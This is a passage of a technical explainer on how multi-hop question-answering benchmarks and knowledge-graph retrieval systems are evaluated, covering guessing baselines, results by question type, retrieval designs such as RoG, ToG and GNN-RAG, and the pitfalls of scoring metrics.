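| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | Look up the same property of two entities and compare | 30% | 24% | 50% |
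| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land? | Follow two relations in sequence | 45% | 42% | Near 0 |
| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | Break one relation into two (mother, then father) and follow both | 4% | 12% | Near 0 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | Find each film's director, look up both birth dates and compare | 21% | 22% | 50% |

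Ho and colleagues publish the share of each of the four question types in the whole dataset. The test-set shares are estimates from their baseline's results, since the scores on the four types, weighted by their shares, must average to the overall scores. By these estimates, inference questions are about three times as common in the test set as in the whole dataset.

Yes/no questions make up 31.2% of the whole dataset. Many of them ask whether two people or films have something in common, and for a random pair the answer is usually "no". Ho and colleagues therefore balanced the two answers. A model that always says "yes" gets half of these questions right and everything else wrong:

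0.312 × 0.5 = 0.156, or about 15.6% overall.

A slightly smarter guesser would also notice when a question names two candidates and pick one of them, which requires no facts about any person or film. The two comparison types make up 51% of the dataset, and this guesser would get about half of them right, for an overall score of roughly 25%. On the test set, where these types are a little less common, it would score about 23%.

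The result for "always yes" is less certain on the test set. Ho and colleagues balanced the answers before they selected the test questions, and the selection may have left more of one answer than the other. A tester can check this by counting the answers. Flipping a coin between "yes" and "no" scores 50% on average on these questions, whatever the balance.

In Mintaka, yes/no and comparative questions together make up 20% of the dataset, so coin flips would earn about 10% overall. Sen and colleagues warn that a model scoring around 50% on these types is not necessarily reasoning. There is a simple correction. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of two-option questions and flips a coin on the rest, its score is

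*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*s* − 1.

A score of 75% therefore corresponds to knowing half of the answers.

### Why the first baseline did worse than a coin flip

When Ho and colleagues released 2WikiMultiHopQA, they tested a neural reading model adapted from the one for HotpotQA. Its answers exactly matched the gold answer on 50.4% of compositional questions and 41.1% of inference questions. They matched on only 26.5% of comparison questions and 18.5% of bridge-comparison questions, although answering by coin flip would have scored about 50% on both of these types.

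The likely cause is that the test contains only questions that a single-hop model had answered wrongly. Suppose that some cue in the text usually points to the correct one of two options. The single-hop model follows the cue, and the questions it gets right go into the training set. In the questions left for the test, the cue points to the wrong option. The baseline trains mostly on questions where the cue works, so it learns to rely on the cue and does worse than chance on the test.

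This effect is especially strong when there are only two options, because two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer. If the baseline always chose one of the two options, its score would be one minus the rate at which it agreed with the single-hop model. A score of 26.5% would mean the two models agreed on 73.5% of comparison questions. Random guessing would still score 50%, because it doesn't depend on any cue.

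Alternatively, the baseline may often have given an answer that was neither option, such as a date. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 27.9% on comparison questions, barely above the 26.5% for exact matches. Few of its wrong answers therefore shared many words with the correct one, but we can't tell from this whether they were the other option. Ho and colleagues report scores by type only for the selected test questions. Running the same baseline on unselected comparison questions would help to show whether the selection caused the low score. A score well above 50% would indicate that it did.

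Bad questions are a less plausible explanation. Graduate students averaged 80.7% on 100 random test questions, although that sample was probably easier than the full test, since the baseline did better on it (50.0% against 36.5%). A recent language model with ordinary retrieval also gets almost all of the comparison questions right. The selection probably accounts for most of the shortfall. Either way, the low score is a poor reason to call comparison questions intrinsically hard.

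### Mintaka results by type

The best of Sen and colleagues' systems in 2022 was a version of T5 that answered closed-book after training on Mintaka. It scored 38% overall, and the breakdown was uneven:

| Type | T5, closed-book | Rigel, following relations in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | about 70% | 0% |
| Comparative | 58% | 43% |
| Intersection | 44% | 30% |
| Superlative | 42% | 13% |
| Generic | 41% | 19% |
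| Ordinal | 30% | 9% |
| Multi-hop | 21% | 9% |
| Difference | 21% | 13% |
| Count | 9% | 50% |

T5 scored 58% on comparatives, but correcting for guesses reduces this to 16%, which is lower than its score on multi-hop questions. Guessing matters even more for weak systems. KVMemNet, which stores triples in a memory and learns which ones to consult, scored 12% overall. It got 52% of the yes/no questions and 29% of the comparatives right, but no more than 12% of any other type. About two thirds of its correct answers came from the two types that are easiest to guess.

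Rigel's 50% on count questions is also misleading, because Rigel cannot count. Sen and colleagues accepted the names of the things being counted in place of the number. For example, they accepted either "Academy Award for Best Supporting Actor" or "1" as the answer to "How many Academy Awards has Jake Gyllenhaal been nominated for?" Rigel scored zero on yes/no questions because it can return only entities.

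Some published scores leave such questions out. Rigel could attempt only 2,809 of Mintaka's 4,000 test questions. It scored 29% on those and 20% on the full set, where the questions it could not attempt were marked wrong. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (Salnikov, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with a similar restriction. It ranks a language model's candidate answers using the shortest paths in Wikidata between each candidate and the entities in the question. An answer such as "yes" or "4" gives it no entity to connect to those in the question. Before comparing two Mintaka scores, a tester should check that they cover the same question types.

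Supplying facts from the graph does not help with every question type either. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) tested KAPING, which fetches triples related to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. On average across several language models, KAPING improved results on every Mintaka question type except comparatives. To answer "Who has won more NBA Season MVPs, LeBron James or Steph Curry", a model needs the awards of both players, and KAPING had trouble retrieving them. On comparatives, it did worse than prompts containing random triples.

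Models have improved a lot since then. *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.4% on Mintaka without being given any evidence. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (Choi, George and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 400 questions drawn from every topic and type, giving each model the same web passages. In English, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored between 78% and 81%. Telling the models to reason for longer added less than one percentage point on average.

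Neither paper breaks these scores down by question type, which is a serious omission. Each complex type makes up a tenth of Mintaka, so in an extreme case a model could score 80% while getting every count question and every difference question wrong.

### Which types are still hard

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 2WikiMultiHopQA by question type. It tested GLM-5.1, a large language model released that year, on 500 questions under three conditions. In the first, the model answered closed-book. In the second, a standard retrieval system found the five passages closest in meaning to the question. In the third, the model used LLM-Wiki, the paper's own system, which rewrites the source texts as linked pages and lets the model search them and follow the links. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, alongside those of the 2020 baseline.

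| System | Comparison | Bridge-comparison | Inference | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Ho and colleagues, 2020 | 27.9 | 20.5 | 62.6 | 59.9 |
| GLM-5.1, closed-book | 81.5 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1, standard retrieval | 98.1 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| GLM-5.1, LLM-Wiki | 98.9 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 83.3 |

The comparison types had the lowest scores in 2020 and now have the highest, while compositional questions are the hardest for GLM-5.1 in all three conditions. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 baseline read ten paragraphs per question and GLM-5.1's retrieval systems searched a shared collection of 3,440 passages. But the reversal is too large for that difference alone to explain.

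Guessing explains part of the new order. If GLM-5.1 guessed with a 50% chance of being right whenever it lacked the answer, its closed-book scores imply that it could answer about 63% of comparison questions and 38% of bridge-comparison questions without guessing. On that assumption, bridge-comparison is the hardest type closed-book, as expected for questions that need four facts.

With retrieval, however, compositional questions remain the hardest even after the correction, which lowers the bridge-comparison score only from 92% to 85%. This is surprising, since a bridge-comparison question involves two bridge entities and a compositional question only one. Part of the reason is probably that compositional questions draw on a much wider range of relations, including causes of death and places of burial. Bridge-comparison questions always ask about the directors or producers of two films,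 and compare only their dates of birth, dates of death or citizenship. Compositional questions also give the model no pair of candidates to choose between when the evidence is incomplete.

In an example of incomplete evidence from Ming and colleagues, a model was asked whether *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go* had the older director. Standard retrieval found pages about both films but none about their directors, whose names are not in the question. The model wrongly answered "The Gamecock". It could easily have guessed correctly, whereas a model that fails to find the page on La La Land's distributor is unlikely to guess "Bernd Eichinger".

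*IndexRAG* (2026) also points to the missing second page as the main obstacle. It adds "bridging facts" to a document collection in advance, each connecting information from separate documents. This raised scores by 5.7 points on compositional questions and 3.7 on inference questions, but by only 1.4 on comparisons and 0.2 on bridge-comparisons. A bridging fact tends to cover only one of the two parallel chains in a bridge-comparison question, so the model still lacks the other.

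Studies that grade the reasoning steps instead of the answers disagree about which question types are hard. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, got the links between steps right on 498 questions. The model scored 0.976 out of 1 on comparisons, 0.634 on compositional and inference questions combined, and 0.308 on bridge-comparisons. But *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined models that write out long chains of thought and found that all of the steps were correct for 94–100% of bridge-comparison questions and 50–68% of comparisons.

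The two studies count different things as errors. Many of the errors that *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* recorded were irrelevant steps before or after the useful ones, so a model could look up both birth dates correctly and still lose credit for adding an unnecessary step. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* tested whether the model connected the steps correctly, which is harder when two chains have to merge. It also found that models sometimes reversed a link in family questions, for example by treating someone's father as their child. In a test of composition, a reversed link is a much more serious error than an unnecessary step.

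## Testing a model with and without evidence

On the compositional questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, GLM-5.1 scored 52.3% from memory and 83.3% when Ming and colleagues let it search a set of linked pages. A score therefore means little unless we know what evidence the model was given.

People who build retrieval systems also need to know which part failed. When a KG-RAG system gives a wrong answer, the search may have fetched the wrong facts, or the language model may have made something up. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, point out that accuracy cannot separate these two failures. They built a new benchmark with paragraph-long answers so that they could check each claim separately.

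With WebQSP, CWQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a program can check separately whether the fetched evidence contains the answer and whether the model gave it. This is a simpler remedy, and probably the main reason these datasets became the usual tests for such systems. The gold answer to a WebQSP question is normally a Freebase entity, which the program can look for in the fetched triples and in the model's answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA provides supporting sentences and evidence triples that allow the same checks. Mintaka is less convenient because it links answers to Wikidata but records no path, so a tester can check whether the answer was in the evidence but not whether the right facts led to it.

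### Four conditions

A full test runs the same model on the same questions under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives with the La La Land question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | What the model remembers, plus lucky guesses |
| Gold evidence | The two triples that lead to Bernd Eichinger | Whether the model can use the right facts once it has them |
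| Retrieved evidence | Whatever the search returns | The search and the model together |
| Retrieved evidence with the answer missing | Triples about the film and its distributor, but none about the founder | What the model does when the search has failed |

The differences between the conditions are more informative than any one score. Suppose a model scores 50% closed-book, 75% with retrieved evidence and 95% with gold evidence. Retrieval has added 25 points, and perfect retrieval could add another 20. In the remaining 5% of cases, either the model answered incorrectly despite having the right facts, or the gold answer is wrong.

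The work needed to prepare gold evidence varies by dataset. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the tester keeps the correct paragraphs and drops the distractors. The standard test, which includes all ten paragraphs, falls between gold and retrieved evidence because the facts are always there but the model has to find them. For WebQSP, the tester runs the stored query and keeps the triples it matched. For Mintaka, someone has to assemble the facts by hand. A high score with gold evidence doesn't necessarily show that the model combined the facts, since a model that receives only two triples can copy the one name that follows "founded by".

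To test a model on evidence that lacks the answer, a tester can either delete the answer from the evidence, which belongs with the tests for remembered facts, or select the questions for which the search didn't find the answer. The questions selected the second way are not a random sample and are probably more obscure than average, so the fair comparison is with the model's closed-book score on the same questions.

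Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the evidence lacks a fact it needs. Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Hopper*, give the example of a question asking for the official flower of the place that Tropical Storm Fabio hit. If the graph lacks the answer, "Yellow Hibiscus", a system that searches step by step may settle for the national flower of Mexico. Wang and Yu train their model to search the graph but let it use its own knowledge when a fact is missing. Xu and colleagues were stricter when they collected expert examples to train GraphWalker, keeping an example only if every answer in it appeared in the evidence the model had retrieved.

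Answering from memory when the search fails makes sense if the only aim is to answer as many questions as possible. But people often connect a model to a graph because they want current, traceable facts. For them, a remembered answer is a failure even when it is correct, yet it gets full credit under the usual metrics. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the questions on which the search failed.

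### Three ways to fetch the facts

Even a small neighbourhood of a knowledge graph is too big to give to a model, so a search has to be selective. Sui and colleagues took DBpedia, a knowledge graph that draws on Wikipedia, and collected every triple within two hops of the entities in their questions. This produced an average of 7,171 entities and almost 349,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) per question. Pruning reduced this to 48 entities and about 2,450 tokens.

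Three well-known systems make this selection in very different ways. Suppose each has to find the founder of the company that distributed La La Land, in a graph that also contains many facts about the film's cast, songs and awards.

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) plans the route before looking at the graph. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The language model reads the question and writes several possible relation paths, such as "distributor → founded by".
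2. A program starts at La La Land, follows each path through the graph and collects what it finds. Here it finds La La Land → distributor → Summit Entertainment → founded by → Bernd Eichinger.
3. The language model reads the question and the collected paths, and writes the answer.

In symbols, the probability of answer *a* to question *q* with graph *G* is

*P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) · *P*(*z* | *q*),

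where the sum runs over all possible plans *z*. The last factor is the chance that the model writes plan *z*, and the one before it is the chance that the model gives answer *a* after reading what that plan retrieved. A good plan is therefore useless to a model that misreads the results, and a good reader cannot rescue a bad plan unless it already knows the answer.

A language model has no built-in list of Freebase's relation names, so Luo and colleagues train it on example plans. They take the plans from the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in each training question and the answer to that question. But a short path may reach the right answer without matching the question's meaning. In their example, the plan for "Who is the child of Alice" is to find the person Alice married and then that person's child, which works only if Alice's husband has no children with anyone else.

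Think-on-Graph (ToG) makes no plan. In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), the language model chooses each step after seeing what the graph offers:

1. The program lists the relations attached to La La Land, such as "director", "composer" and "distributor".
2. The model keeps the few that look most useful for the question.
3. The program follows those relations and lists the entities they lead to, and the model again keeps the most promising.
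4. The model judges whether it has enough to answer. It has a distributor but no founder, so the search starts again from Summit Entertainment.
5. Once the model judges that it has enough, it writes the answer.

This is a form of beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial paths and discards the rest. If the model drops "distributor" in the first round, it may never reach Summit Entertainment. According to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), the system prompts the model after every round to judge whether it has enough information to reach the final answer. This stopping rule is a weakness in a test of reasoning, because a model that has memorized who founded Summit may well stop after one hop and supply the second from memory. The method also needs many model calls. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-G*, found that ToG called its language model an average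 of 21.7 times per CWQ question.

GNN-RAG gives the search to a different kind of model. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that learns from the links in a graph. Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, use one as follows:

1. A program cuts out the part of the graph around La La Land.
2. The GNN gives every entity in that part a score for how likely it is to be the answer.
3. The program takes the entities with the highest scores, which should include Bernd Eichinger, and finds the shortest path to each from La La Land.
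4. The program writes these paths out as text, and a language model reads them and answers.

The GNN represents each entity *v* by a list of numbers, *h*(*v*), and updates the list once per layer:

new *h*(*v*) = ψ( old *h*(*v*), Σ ω(*q*, *r*) · *m*(*v*′, *v*) )

Each neighbour *v*′ sends a message *m*. The weight ω reflects how relevant the connecting relation *r* is to the question *q*, and the function ψ combines the weighted messages with the entity's existing representation. Information passes from La La Land to Summit Entertainment in the first layer, and from Summit to Eichinger in the second. A network with three layers can therefore carry information across three hops.

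The three designs leave different amounts of the composition to the language model. ToG's model has to recognise the bridge entity and continue from it, unless it answers from memory. RoG's model has to work out which two relations the question involves, but a program does both lookups. In GNN-RAG, the language model receives finished paths, each ending in a candidate answer, and only has to choose among them. A high GNN-RAG score can show that the whole system handles two-hop questions well, but is poor evidence that the language model does.

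### How often the evidence contains the answer

Retrieval coverage describes whether the evidence given to the model contains the answer and the path to it. Published figures usually cover only the answer. Mavromatis and Karypis report "answer coverage", the share of questions for which the search fetched at least one correct answer. They measured it on WebQSP for RoG's search and for two versions of their own network. The token counts are medians.

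| Search method | One-hop questions: coverage | Tokens | Two-hop questions: coverage | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 87.1% | 150 | 82.1% | 435 |
| GNN with one layer | 83.6% | 112 | 79.8% | 2,582 |
| GNN with three layers | 82.4% | 105 | 88.5% | 357 |

The three-layer network does best on two-hop questions, as expected from how it passes information along. RoG does best on one-hop questions, where the main difficulty is matching the question's wording to the right relation, which language models do well. Mavromatis and Karypis therefore also tried giving the language model the paths from both methods.

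Reports of coverage should always include the size of the evidence. A system could reach very high coverage by giving the model everything within two hops, but the model would then have to find the answer among thousands of entities. The one-layer network returns about seven times as much text as the three-layer network on two-hop questions, and its coverage is lower.

Coverage also limits how far a score can reflect reading. If a share *c* of questions is covered, and the model answers a share *a* of the covered questions and a share *b* of the others correctly, its total score is

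*s* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *b*.

RoG's published score on WebQSP is 85.7%. Its overall coverage must lie between the two figures in the table, 82.1% and 87.1%. Even at the top of that range, a model with no other source of answers would have to answer 98% of the covered questions correctly to reach that score (0.857 / 0.871). Some of RoG's correct answers therefore probably came from the model's memory. However, the coverage and the score come from different papers, whose set-ups may not match exactly.

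Answer coverage overstates how well the search worked in two ways. For the question about Robert Pattinson's films, the search gets full credit for fetching one film out of many. It also gets full credit when the answer appears in an irrelevant triple, such as one that lists Eichinger as the producer of another film. To measure coverage of the path, a tester would have to compare the fetched triples with the query stored in WebQSP or the evidence triples stored in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

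Many systems search a piece of the graph extracted in advance for each question. Xu and colleagues instead run GraphWalker on the whole of Freebase, which is harder because there are far more wrong paths to follow. They report a "retrieval rate", the share of questions for which the gold answer appeared in anything the model looked up. They assume that the graph contains the answer to every question, so they don't test what happens when the answer is missing.

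### fs1, which uses the graph only in training

Researchers can also train a model on a graph and then withhold the graph during testing. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model answers more accurately from memory after training on reasoning that follows paths in a knowledge graph. They call the method fs1.

They gave the 3,519 development questions in CWQ to two models that write out long chains of thought, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the chains that ended in a correct answer, about 3,400 in all. Then they repeated the process with a program that searched Wikidata for the shortest paths between the entities in each question and the gold answer, and added those paths to the prompt. This produced about 3,900 correct chains.

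The two rounds also give a rough comparison between closed-book answers and answers with something close to gold evidence. A language model acting as judge accepted 49% of the answers without paths and 65% of those with them. The percentages may not cover the same questions, because the 3,886 correct chains in the round with paths imply about 6,000 attempts, whereas the round without paths had about 7,000. Even when the paths in their prompts led to the gold answer, the models got about a third of the answers wrong.

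The quality of the paths may be part of the reason. One question asks for the geographic region of the country that used the Ottoman lira. According to the paths in the prompt, a man named Konstantin Bazili was born in Istanbul, and Istanbul has the "work location" Near East. Neither fact concerns the currency. QwQ-32B identified the Ottoman Empire from memory, took the paths' mention of the Near East as a hint, and concluded that this must be the intended answer. The answer was correct, so the chain went into the training set as an example of reasoning grounded in a graph.

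Zhang and colleagues then trained eight models, with between 360 million and 32 billion parameters, on each set of chains. They tested them on six benchmarks with 23,900 questions in total, including CWQ, Mintaka and WebQSP. There were four set-ups: the original model, the original model with an instruction to think step by step, the model trained on plain chains, and the model trained on chains with graph paths. No model received any evidence during the test, so all four are closed-book. These are the results for the smallest and largest of the Qwen2.5 models, with one attempt per question and another language model as judge:

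| Model and benchmark | Original | Told to think step by step | Trained on plain chains | Trained on chains with graph paths (fs1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, CWQ | 13.5% | 16.1% | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 billion, Mintaka | 13.1% | 21.4% | 17.8% | 20.2% |
| 0.5 billion, WebQSP | 17.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| 32 billion, CWQ | 42.8% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| 32 billion, Mintaka | 67.4% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
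| 32 billion, WebQSP | 62.1% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

Training helped the small model a lot. The large model gained about five points on CWQ, the source of the training questions, but lost about as much on WebQSP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models already store more knowledge and so depend less on guidance from the graph.

Comparing the last two columns isolates the graph's contribution, since both kinds of training teach a model to write long chains of thought. For the large model, the difference is between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Across all eight models and six benchmarks, fs1 beat training on plain chains in only about a third of the 48 comparisons. There is little sign that the graph paths helped when models had one attempt per question.

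The main evidence for fs1 comes from repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model answer each question 16 times and counted the question as correct if any answer was correct, a measure called pass@16. fs1 beat the original model by 6 to 14 points. They acknowledge that pass@16 is an upper limit, because in practice something would have to pick out the correct answer. A model can also raise its score by varying its answers. A fifth of Mintaka's questions have only two options, such as yes or no, and a model that guesses at random 16 times on one of these will almost certainly be correct at least once.

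They also report that fs1 helps most on questions that need three or more hops, based on pass@16 results from SimpleQA, another of the six benchmarks. They counted the Wikidata relations recorded for each question and treated questions with none as needing more than three hops. The group with the most hops therefore includes questions with no recorded path, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to hops.

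### Scores in 2026

Three papers from 2026 report results with and without a graph, though for different models. Xu and colleagues report exact match, Wang and Yu report Hits@1, and Tan and colleagues report accuracy. Each pair of figures in the table gives the closed-book score, then the score with the graph.

| Source | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 → 79.6 | 45.5 → 63.4 |
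| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 → 76.7 | 50.1 → 69.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.9 → 68.4 | 25.7 → 40.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained as GraphWalker | 50.9 → 91.5 | 25.7 → 79.6 |
| Wang and Yu | GPT-4o-mini | 66.0 → 84.4 | 42.3 → 54.4 |
| Wang and Yu | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4 → 81.3 | 31.9 → 52.4 |
| Wang and Yu | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 → 72.6 | 31.3 → 44.8 |
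| Wang and Yu | Qwen2.5-7B, trained as KG-Hopper | 47.0 → 83.2 | 31.3 → 61.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with Qwen3-32B added in the graph condition | 63.3 → 86.0 | 37.6 → 66.2 |

The graph helps every model, usually by 10 to 30 points. GraphWalker has the highest scores, although it runs on a fairly small model. All the models tested are small or older, so the table does not show how the strongest models of 2026 would score with the same graph.

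The gain from evidence depends as much on the closed-book score as on the score with evidence. Two papers test GPT-4o-mini on WebQSP, and the graph seems to add 32.5 points in one and 18.4 in the other, mostly because the closed-book scores differ by 19 points. Differences in prompts and scoring probably account for much of the gap between the closed-book scores. A gain is therefore meaningful only when the same team measured both scores in the same way.

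For the trained models, the closed-book figures come from the same model before training. A better control would be the trained model without its graph, because training may also have taught it some facts or the expected form of the answers. GraphWalker's WebQSP result also needs some caution, because every CWQ question extends a WebQSP question. Xu and colleagues trained only on CWQ and present the result as transfer to a new task. They found negligible overlap between the benchmarks and their 15,000 synthetic training questions, but another 6,000 training questions came directly from CWQ, and some of those may extend questions in the WebQSP test set.

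Access to the graph is not enough for a high score. With the same tools and the same copy of Freebase, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.7% on CWQ before training and 79.6% after it. Tan and colleagues raised a model's score without any training. With the same access to retrieval and the same average number of calls, Qwen3-32B scored 48.5% on CWQ when it handled everything in a single role, and 68.0% when one copy planned the search and another explored the graph and checked the evidence. A low score with retrieved evidence may therefore reflect a poor search procedure more than an inability to combine facts.

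Tan and colleagues also include a control for systems that use two language models. They put each question to both models without a graph and count it as correct if either model answers correctly. On GrailQA, another Freebase benchmark, the small model Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini together scored 26.0% this way, compared with 76.0% when they worked through the graph. Pooling the two models' stored knowledge therefore cannot explain the gain.

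Even a model that always searches may not need what it finds. Wang and Yu reward their model for each use of the search tool, up to a limit, so that it does not rely only on memory. In one of their examples of good behaviour, the model is asked for Utah's time zone, writes that it has no specific knowledge of this, searches for Utah, and reports the result. Most language models know Utah's time zone, so we can't tell from the model's statement whether the search was necessary. Its closed-book score on the same question is better evidence.

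### What one total can hide

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 81.3% on WebQSP with the graph, one of the higher scores in the table, and 77.4% without it. That is about 81 correct answers per 100 questions with the graph and 77 without. To find out what retrieval did, a tester has to compare the two sets of answers question by question. The totals below are the rounded scores, and the four inner numbers are invented to fit them.

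| | Right with evidence | Wrong with evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 71 | 6 | 77 |
| Wrong closed-book | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The model answered 81 questions correctly with retrieval, but it could already answer 71 of them from memory. Retrieval corrected 10 of the 23 answers that the model had got wrong and left the other 13 wrong. It also made 6 correct answers wrong, perhaps because irrelevant facts misled the model.

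The published totals are compatible with very different tables. If retrieval turned no correct answers wrong, it fixed only 4 wrong ones. If it turned 19 wrong, it fixed all 23 questions the model had missed. In the first case, retrieval does almost nothing. In the second, it is excellent at supplying missing facts, but the model needs to learn when to ignore the retrieved evidence. An engineer would respond to these two cases in opposite ways.

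By comparison, untrained Qwen2.5-7B in the same paper went from about 47 correct answers to 73 with retrieval, so retrieval must have fixed at least 26 answers. Its total is still lower, so someone choosing a question-answering system might prefer the larger model. Someone studying whether models can use supplied facts would learn more from the smaller one, because it answers more questions correctly with evidence that it gets wrong from memory.

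With only 100 questions, the difference between 10 and 6 could easily be chance. If retrieval made no difference, each of the 16 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With the same proportions across all 1,639 WebQSP test questions, such a split would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Some answers also change because language models do not always give the same answer twice. The tester can run the closed-book test a second time to count these changes and judge whether the evidence changed more answers than repetition alone.

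## Scoring the answers

Comparing two sets of answers question by question requires a rule for deciding which answers are right. Papers on these datasets use several rules, and the same response can score 0% under one and 100% under another.

### Exact match, F1 and hits

Most scoring programs start by normalising the text. They convert it to lower case and remove punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) then compares a prediction *p* with a gold answer *a*:

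EM = 1 if norm(*p*) = norm(*a*), and 0 otherwise.

Word-level F1 gives partial credit. If *p* and *a* have *n* words in common,

precision = *n* / (number of words in *p*)
recall = *n* / (number of words in *a*)
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For the La La Land question, the answer "Eichinger" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against the gold answer "Bernd Eichinger", so its F1 is 67%, which seems reasonable for an incomplete name. But an answer that names the wrong person can score higher. The gold answer to the question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". A model that stops after one hop will name the father, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", which shares five of its six words with the gold answer and so has an F1 of 83%.

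Questions with several answers need a comparison of sets. If *P* is the set of predicted answers, *A* is the set of gold answers, and |*P* ∩ *A*| is the number of answers in both,

precision = |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*P*|
recall = |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|
F1 = 2 · |*P* ∩ *A*| / (|*P*| + |*A*|)
Hits@1 = 1 if the top-ranked prediction is in *A*, and 0 otherwise
Hits@Any = 1 if at least one prediction is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

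A paper normally reports each score averaged over all questions. The average F1 therefore can't be calculated from the average precision and recall, and it can be lower than both.

Suppose the question is "Who was in the Beatles when they recorded Abbey Road?" The four gold answers are John Lennon, Paul McCartney, George Harrison and Ringo Starr. A model answers with George Martin, John Lennon, Paul McCartney, Brian Epstein and Mick Jagger. Two of its five names are right.

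| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole set | The sets differ | 0% |
| Hits@1 | George Martin, the first name, is wrong | 0% |
| Word-level F1 against the best single gold answer | 2 of 10 predicted words, 2 of 2 gold words | 33% |
| Set precision | 2/5 | 40% |
| Set F1 | 4/9 | 44% |
| Set recall | 2/4 | 50% |
| Word-level F1 against all gold answers joined together | 5 of 10 predicted words, 5 of 8 gold words | 56% |
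| Hits@Any | At least one name is right | 100% |

The scores range from 0 to 100%. Hits@1 would have been 100% if the model had listed the same names with John Lennon first. Word-level F1 on the joined lists is higher than set F1 because George Martin, the producer, shares a first name with George Harrison.

Even "exact match" can mean two things when the gold answer is a list. The scoring script *eval utils* compares the prediction with each gold answer and keeps the best score, so a model that answers only "John Lennon" gets 100% when he is one of several gold answers. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang and colleagues require the whole set to match, so the same answer scores 0.

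### Hits@1 without a ranking

Hits@1 comes from systems that rank candidate answers. A language model usually writes text instead of a ranking, so researchers have to decide what counts as its top answer. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how KG-RAG papers describe their scores with the code that computes them. The papers on RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever all describe their main score as Hits@1, but none of their programs ranks answers. The code for RoG and GNN-RAG counts a question as correct if a gold answer appears anywhere in the generated text. Other papers, including the one on ToG, report an "accuracy" that may mean exact match or this looser test, depending on the paper.

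Under the looser test, an extra name can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model has narrowed the founder of a company down to five people and considers them equally likely. If it names one, its expected score is 20%. If it names all five, it scores 100%. Set F1 reduces the incentive to name all five but doesn't remove it, because the expected F1 is 20% for one name and 33% for all five. Only precision has the same expected value, 20%, either way.

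Some wrong answers also pass. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "not Barack Obama", which counts as correct when the gold answer is "Barack Obama". The problem is worse for questions with two options. A model asked whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first will always be marked correct if it repeats both names before choosing. If the program matches strings of letters rather than whole words, it will also find "no" inside "know" and "2" inside "1924".

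For systems that search a graph, the looser version of Hits@1 is almost the same measure as answer coverage, since both require only one correct answer. A program that printed everything the search fetched, without using a language model, would score at least as high as the search's coverage. RoG's WebQSP score was close to the top of the range for its coverage. This could be because the model produced some answers from memory, or because it tended to copy out most of the candidates.

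On one benchmark, Zhou and colleagues scored RoG at 69.5% by the looser Hits@1 and 44.0% by a similarly lenient F1. For PoG, another KG-RAG system, the figures were 57.6% and 30.2%. One paper's Hits@1 is therefore not comparable with another paper's F1 or exact match, and two figures labelled "Hits@1" are comparable only if the scoring code computes them the same way. For this reason, the WebQSP and CWQ scores from the three 2026 papers above do not form a ranking.

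Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Zhou and colleagues' main result was that systems do much worse when a fact is missing from the graph, and it held under both strict and lenient scoring. But even within one paper, a change that makes a model's answers longer can look like an improvement.

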